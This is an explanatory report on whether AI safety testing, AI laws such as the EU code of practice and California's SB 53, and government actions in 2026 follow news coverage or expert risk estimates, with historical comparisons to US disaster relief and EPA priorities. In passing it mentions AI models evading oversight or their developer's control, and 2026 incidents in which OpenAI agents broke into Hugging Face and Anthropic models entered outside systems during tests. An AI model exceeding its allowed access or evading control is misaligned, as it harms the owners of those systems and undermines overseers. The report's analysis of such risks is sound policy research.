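Examining a model would not reveal any of the three risks that have no identified test. For example, two companies could have identical AI systems, with one selling access to anyone at a low price and the other giving a single government exclusive access. Both systems would get the same score on every test, but the second company's decision could shift far more power.

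No test of a finished model can show whether its developer skipped a month of safety work because a rival was about to release something, or whether regulators have the staff to check the developer's claims.

Saeri and colleagues make the same distinction. In their view, the AI system itself directly enables the harm from dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment. One safeguard on a widely used model can therefore reduce several of these risks at once. They attribute concentrated power largely to market structure and to how the gains from AI are distributed. They argue that competition policy and labour protections are better remedies for it than work by a developer's safety team.

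Reducing one kind of risk can increase the other. Restricting Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners made it harder for criminals to misuse, but it also meant that a private company chose which organisations could use its most capable system. A cyber evaluation can support the case for restricting access, but it can't measure how much power the restriction gives those partners.

Researchers could still measure these risks by tracking how much of the world's AI computing power the largest companies own, how many organisations can use the most capable models, or how many days developers spend on testing before each release. If testing times fell whenever a rival was about to launch a model, that would be evidence of dangerous competition. Such evaluations of companies and markets would require records that companies have little reason to publish.

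### Headlines, laws or ease of measurement?

News coverage does not explain well what companies test. Jobs and other social effects were the most reported AI harms from 2022 to 2024, but OpenAI's tracked categories don't include them. Biological weapons received little coverage but are among the companies' main concerns.

Headlines about ChatGPT can't have prompted the popular benchmarks either, because MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA all appeared before its release in November 2022. But reporting on biased algorithms in the 2010s may have encouraged researchers to build tests for bias. Prandi and colleagues think the focus on bias and false statements reflects the history of worries about AI, which began with failures that people could see and criticise.

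Legal duties are also an incomplete explanation. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Vanschoren described the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind while the EU's code of practice was still a draft. The companies may have anticipated the law, but the drafters may equally have borrowed from the companies. The lists also differ, since harmful manipulation is one of the EU code's main risks but not one of OpenAI's three tracked categories.

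Ease of measurement explains more. Multiple-choice questions have known answers, so a computer can mark thousands in minutes. To test whether a model evades oversight, researchers must build a realistic setting, let the model act in it and work out what it was trying to do. Yu and colleagues observe that most safety benchmarks use prompts "optimized for ease of measurement".

The Delphi study puts cyberattacks and weapons in one category with a single estimate, yet the public tests for cyber skills are more mature. This suggests that the experts' ranking doesn't determine which tests exist. When a model breaks into a practice computer, software can confirm it at once. Nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a working biological weapon, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the model knows. The experts may have been more worried about cyberattacks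 than weapons, which would weaken the comparison.

Environmental harm does not fit this explanation well. Electricity and water use are among the easiest effects of AI to measure, and the Delphi experts rated environmental harm among the most likely causes of catastrophe once mitigations are in place. Yet it isn't one of OpenAI's tracked categories, probably because safety evaluations help a company decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Electricity use may affect where a company builds a data centre, but it is unlikely to stop a release.

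### The case for attention

Risks can become easier to measure. Nobody could measure an AI agent's autonomy in hours of human work until METR timed people on the same tasks. None of the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP tested several agents working together, but nine in the 2026 review focused on this. Someone had to decide that each of these risks was worth the effort of measuring, and attention from specialists, donors or the public could influence such decisions.

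Among safety evaluations, tests of how chatbots affect vulnerable users are the most likely to have been influenced by the news. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports results on suicide and self-harm, mental health, and emotional reliance. Anthropic includes user wellbeing in its tests of Claude Sonnet 5. Overreliance ranked near the bottom by severity in the Delphi study, so the experts' estimates don't explain why companies test for it, but the growing number of reports about users harmed by chatbots might.

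OpenAI gives another reason. It built the tests around cases where its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses". A company with hundreds of millions of users can find such cases in its own records. It may also fear lawsuits or want to stop hurting people. News reports could have added to any of these motives, but the cards don't show whether they did.

Public attention might matter most for risks that have no tests. Companies already have reasons to measure a model's hacking skills, since they need to know which safeguards it requires. They have much less reason to publish figures on their own power, or on how much testing they cut to keep up with a rival. Journalists and legislators could press for those figures, but news coverage in September 2026 was mainly about extinction.

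## Do laws and governments follow headlines or estimates?

AI laws and policies don't closely match either news coverage or the experts' ranking of risks. They most often address security flaws, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency. None of these four subjects is among the experts' five most severe risks, and American journalists wrote more about jobs and misuse. Rules for the most capable models are closer to the experts' ranking, partly because experts helped write them. Older research shows that news coverage can change what governments do, but too little happened in 2026 to show how much it has changed what they do about AI.

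### What a thousand documents cover

The largest count of what AI rules cover comes from MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. According to CSET, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare more than 950 documents with the MIT risk taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* extends this to more than 1,000 documents that were in the archive on 23 March 2026.

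| Risks that the most documents cover | Risks that the fewest documents cover |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Multi-agent risks |
| Loss of privacy | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Lack of transparency | Power centralisation |
| Governance failure (unreliable result) | Environmental harm |

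The result for governance failure, meaning that laws and institutions don't keep up with AI, is unusable. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warns that the language model did not interpret the term well enough. Nearly every AI law uses words about governance, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that such words led the model to count documents as covering risks they did not really address. Other counts may therefore also be too high.

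Six documents are also a weak test of a language model. A model that makes mistakes on one in ten documents, on average, would have a 53% chance of making none on six. The researchers are still working on a systematic validation.

Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals. A bill that died in committee counts as much as a law that binds every large developer, so the map reflects what American politicians want to discuss more than what the law requires.

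Even so, the results don't seem to match the news closely. The privacy and security domain came sixth of seven in American coverage up to 2024, yet both of its risks are among those covered by the most documents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm came first in the news, but three of its six risks are among the five covered by the fewest documents. Job losses, probably the most familiar subject in that domain, fall under a risk that is not one of those five.

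The documents don't follow the experts either. In the Delphi study, the five risks that experts rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, competitive dynamics, and false information that AI spreads by mistake. None of these is among the four reliable entries in the left-hand column. This doesn't prove that legislators avoid the worst risks, because four risks drawn at random from the 24 would include none of the experts' top five more than a third of the time.

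The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that legislation addresses risks that fit established legal concepts. Privacy and computer security had laws, regulators and specialist lawyers long before ChatGPT. A legislator who wants to protect personal data from an AI company can adapt an existing law, but no standard statute covers AI systems that interact with one another in harmful ways.

### The gap on concentrated power

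Legislators seem to be neglecting power centralisation. Of the five risks that experts rated most severe, it is the only one that is also among the five risks covered by the fewest documents. Experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

However, AGORA only collects documents that directly address AI. A competition authority can block a merger between two AI companies under a law that never mentions AI, and constitutional limits on a president apply whatever technology the president uses. Similarly, limits on a power station's emissions still apply when the station supplies a data centre. Older laws may therefore cover much of what is missing from the map.

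The experts' estimate is also broad, since it covers an unfair division of AI's profits as well as dictatorship. Some of these concerns fall under tax law, which AGORA would include only if it dealt directly with AI.

Part of the gap is probably real, though. Competition law deals with companies, so it would do little to stop a government from using AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders. Legislators also have less reason to restrict a power that their own side could use. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to check whether a particular abuse, such as a company secretly controlling the AI systems that a government relies on, would break any existing law.

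### What the law calls a catastrophe

The European Union and California have both written rules specifically for the most capable models. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. CSET lists four risks that developers must always assess under the code:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive use of AI in cyberattacks
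- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, they estimate its likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. The code sets no death toll above which a risk counts as "systemic".

The first three risks are close to those the Delphi experts rated highest among risks that a single model can create. Manipulation fits less well because, although experts often named deliberate disinformation as a top concern, the false information among their five most severe risks is the kind that AI spreads by mistake. The list of four omits concentration of power and racing between developers. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models, so it is better suited to dangers a provider can find by examining its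 own model.

Experts directly influenced this list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes a statement from the people who led the drafting, whom the European Commission had appointed as independent AI experts. The Delphi study can't have influenced them, because it began two months after the code appeared. The code could have influenced the study, if some panellists had learned from it which risks to take seriously.

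The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from publicly accessible information and from lawful activities of the federal government.

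The table compares these definitions with the thresholds that forecasters used.

| Rule or forecast | Deaths | Financial damage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion | One incident involving a highly capable model |
| LEAP, smaller event | At least 50 | $100 billion | One event driven by AI |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Gradual and intangible harm also counts |
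| LEAP, larger event | Over 10% of humanity | – | Deaths within five years |
| EU code | No number | No number | Four named risks and any others the developer finds |

California's threshold for deaths is almost the same as LEAP's lower one, but its threshold for financial damage is a hundred times lower. If an AI system, acting largely on its own, attacked a power grid and did $10 billion in damage without killing anyone, the attack would meet California's definition of a catastrophe. It would be too small for either LEAP question or for the Delphi study's top level.

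LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of their smaller event by 2050, but that event is not a catastrophe as California defines it. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. LEAP's forecasters thought that disasters would most often come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A faulty program that shuts down a hospital network does not easily fit any scenario that Goodwin lists, and it might run on a much smaller model. California's law could therefore miss infrastructure errors, one of the two kinds of AI disaster that the forecasters consider most likely.

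An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis described a threshold of more than 100 people and a later one gave 50, so the number was open to negotiation. The law doesn't define how probable a "material" risk must be, so an expert who puts a danger at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% could both argue that it qualifies.

Other bills have set different thresholds. In 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum compared SB 53 with a version of New York's RAISE Act that required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That requirement excludes many unlikely disasters, however large, whereas a risk can be foreseeable even if its probability is low.

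SB 53 also grew out of expert advice. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 and then convened a working group on advanced models. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 turned that advice into law. The legislature passed it in September 2025, a year before extinction became a mass news story. The first wave of extinction headlines, in 2023, could still have helped persuade politicians to legislate.

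TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* argues that regulators in most industries would respond to estimates as high as the Delphi panel's with intensive scrutiny, whereas most AI frameworks are voluntary or state only general principles. Experts may have supplied the definitions of danger, but the weak enforcement suggests that their probability estimates have had less influence.

### A storm during the Olympics

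It is hard to show that news coverage causes policy, because serious events attract both reporters and officials. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) worked around this problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*. They examined which of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 received American relief.

A storm in India killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little other breaking news. American television networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which made its victims eligible for aid. Another storm in India killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks did not cover that storm, and its victims received no aid from the US government.

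Competing news works like a lottery that decides which disasters appear on television, because a school shooting in Georgia, for example, can't make an Indian storm more or less deadly. Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games were on and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that evening news programmes gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. They then compared disasters after adjusting for country, type of disaster, year and month.

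| Competing news | Change in chance of TV coverage | Change in chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes for the top three items | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Olympic Games | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |

These changes are large, given that only about 10% of the disasters got television coverage and about 20% got relief. During the Olympics, a disaster needed three times as many deaths as usual to have the same chance of relief. In the busiest news periods, it needed about six times as many as in the quietest.

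If competing news affects relief only by crowding out coverage, dividing the second change by the first gives the effect of coverage on relief. The first row gives 3/4, or 75 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg's preferred estimate is 68 points, with a standard error of 25, so the effect could plausibly be as low as 19 points. Using the Olympics alone gives 110 points, which is impossible for a change in probability and shows how imprecise the method is.

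The 68-point effect applies only to disasters that would make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. News coverage matters much less for a huge disaster that is certain to get aid, or a tiny one that has no chance of it. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is at most about 16 points.

Competing news could also affect relief directly, if officials were too busy with a crisis at home to think about a storm abroad. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the periods with the most competing news in one test and the four most political Summer Olympics in another. The estimates changed little, although dropping the busiest periods made them much less certain.

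Coverage also favoured certain kinds of disaster. A food shortage had to kill about 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of appearing on the news. Famines, like most gradual harms from AI, rarely produce a single dramatic event.

These results apply better to a regulator opening an inquiry or an official filing a lawsuit than to a legislature passing a law. The regulator and the official are in a position more like the ambassador's. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone, and until 2002 this immediately released at most $25,000. Passing a law takes months of hearings and votes, which gives experts and lobbyists time to change it.

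Eisensee and Strömberg suspect that news influences foreign policy more than domestic policy, because people can judge local schools and hospitals from experience. An AI catastrophe resembles a foreign disaster in this respect, since voters know about it only from what others tell them.

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, by Snyder and Strömberg, compares American congressional districts that closely match newspapers' sales areas with districts that don't. Where the match was poor, newspapers covered the local representative less and voters knew less about them. Snyder and Strömberg also found that coverage affected what politicians did and what policies resulted.

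### Toxic waste and indoor air

Eisensee and Strömberg studied decisions about single events. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides an older example of how a government divides its effort among many dangers. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls.

Morgenstern, who led the study, described its method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). The experts made separate rankings for cancer, other health problems, ecological damage, and harm to things such as buildings and visibility. Their data were worse than they had hoped, so they filled the gaps with judgment, much as AI experts do.

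In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the study team, compared the results with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The table combines his comparison with Morgenstern's account of where the agency put its effort.

| Problem | Experts' ranking | EPA effort | Public concern (rank of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High (1) |
| Pesticides | High | Low | Medium (7 and 8) |
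| Chemicals at work | High for health | Low | Medium (6) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low (10) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low (11) |
| Global warming | High for ecology, low for health | Low | Low (15) |

Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later reported that EPA's outside science advisers had reached the same conclusion about the agency's funding. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) describes how this happened. People took their worries to Congress, Congress passed a law on each problem, and the agency spent the money Congress gave it for that problem.

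The priorities did not match public opinion perfectly. The public ranked accidents at chemical plants third, but Morgenstern lists accidental releases of toxic chemicals among the problems that received little effort. The study compared priorities with polls and did not measure news coverage.

Allen's figures suggest that the news contributed to public concern. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal one of the most serious environmental problems, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. Most of the concerned respondents must have learned about the danger some way other than living near it. Lee Thomas, the head of the agency, told the journal that people got most of their information about the environment from the mass media.

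Spending more on a lower-ranked risk wasn't always a mistake. Some risks were low because the agency had already spent heavily on them, as with industrial water pollution, and they could rise again if it stopped. The experts, like the Delphi panel, had also ignored how much it would cost to reduce each risk. Allen added that a waste site can seriously endanger a few people who never agreed to it, which may justify more attention than the national average alone would.

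Still, Morgenstern suspected that shifting money towards the neglected problems would do more good, because the first steps on a new problem tend to be cheap and effective. The experts' warning about global warming, which the public ranked last of 15 problems, also looks justified today. Allen thought people would worry more about it once they knew more. Expert estimates can be most useful when a danger has not yet made much news.

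The experts' ranking did influence the agency, but this took years and a deliberate effort. GAO reports that all ten of the agency's regional offices did their own comparisons of risks. For the 1994 budget, the agency told these offices to request money for the problems that ranked highest.

### What happened in 2026

AI policy moved much faster in 2026 than environmental policy had in the 1980s.

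| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government suspends foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models |
| 1 July | The models return |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a security test |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic discloses that its models entered outside systems during tests |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and extinction becomes a leading news story |
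| The following week | Senator Bernie Sanders plans to brief senators on AI's dangers |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The June decision was the most drastic. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as an export-control directive that barred any foreign national from using Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then had to withdraw both models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

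The directive came before the summer's security incidents and almost three months before Coxon resigned, so neither can have caused it. Extinction was still a minor news topic in the first half of the year, so concern about what the models could do is a more plausible motive than doomsday headlines. Other coverage, such as stories about AI and hacking, may have contributed.

Timing proves much less about government actions that came after the headlines. Axios reported in the week of Coxon's resignation that Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was calling senators to a briefing on its "extraordinary dangers". The briefing may well have been a response to the public alarm. The proposal may be older, because Sanders could have started work on it before Axios reported it.

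California sued OpenAI ten weeks after the resignation, but the lawsuit concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Lawyers need time to investigate, so a case about a July incident could easily have reached court in November without any extinction stories. The stories may still have made officials more eager to bring it.

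News can also follow politics. Eisensee and Strömberg cite research that found influential politicians had spoken about the crisis in Somalia before the television networks decided to cover it, although people often attribute the American intervention there in 1992 to television pictures. Sanders's briefing could similarly have produced headlines as well as responded to them.

A count of new bills would be more informative than a single example. Suppose members of Congress normally introduce ten AI bills a month and introduce twelve in the month after a wave of headlines. Ten would probably have appeared anyway, and the other two could easily be chance. If the number rose to forty while bills on other subjects stayed level, headlines would be a much better explanation, although a real incident in the same month could still be the cause.

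Researchers could also copy the Olympics method by comparing how often regulators opened an inquiry into AI incidents from busy and quiet news weeks. They would need about 610 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 14% in the share that led to an inquiry, which is the size of the Olympics effect on relief. AI incidents may become that common, but there are far too few major AI laws to study this way.

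### Will a government block a release?

LEAP's forecasters expect governments to intervene more. In the survey that ended on 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, safety concerns would lead the US, the UK or the EU to restrict an AI system's first release to the public. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034, which implies a chance of roughly one in six each year between those dates if no restriction has happened yet.

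This 50% forecast suggests that experts don't expect governments to wait for a major disaster before imposing a restriction. The same panel's answers imply about a 16% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Even if every such event led to a restriction, that would account for only 16 of the 50 percentage points. The other 34 would have to come from governments responding to a smaller incident, a dangerous test result, public pressure or an expert warning.

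Forecasters who expected early action pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld a Mythos model, which they saw as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also mentioned the powers the EU was due to gain in August 2026 under Article 93 of its AI Act. Those who expected later action thought companies' own restraint would make government orders unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

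Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this did not count, because the models were already public and the question asked about an initial release. GPT-5.6 is a harder case, since OpenAI limited its release at the government's request, and a request may not count as a restriction. The 50% forecast covers only restrictions on a model's initial release, so it understates the chance of any government interference with an AI model by 2030, which already occurred with the suspension.
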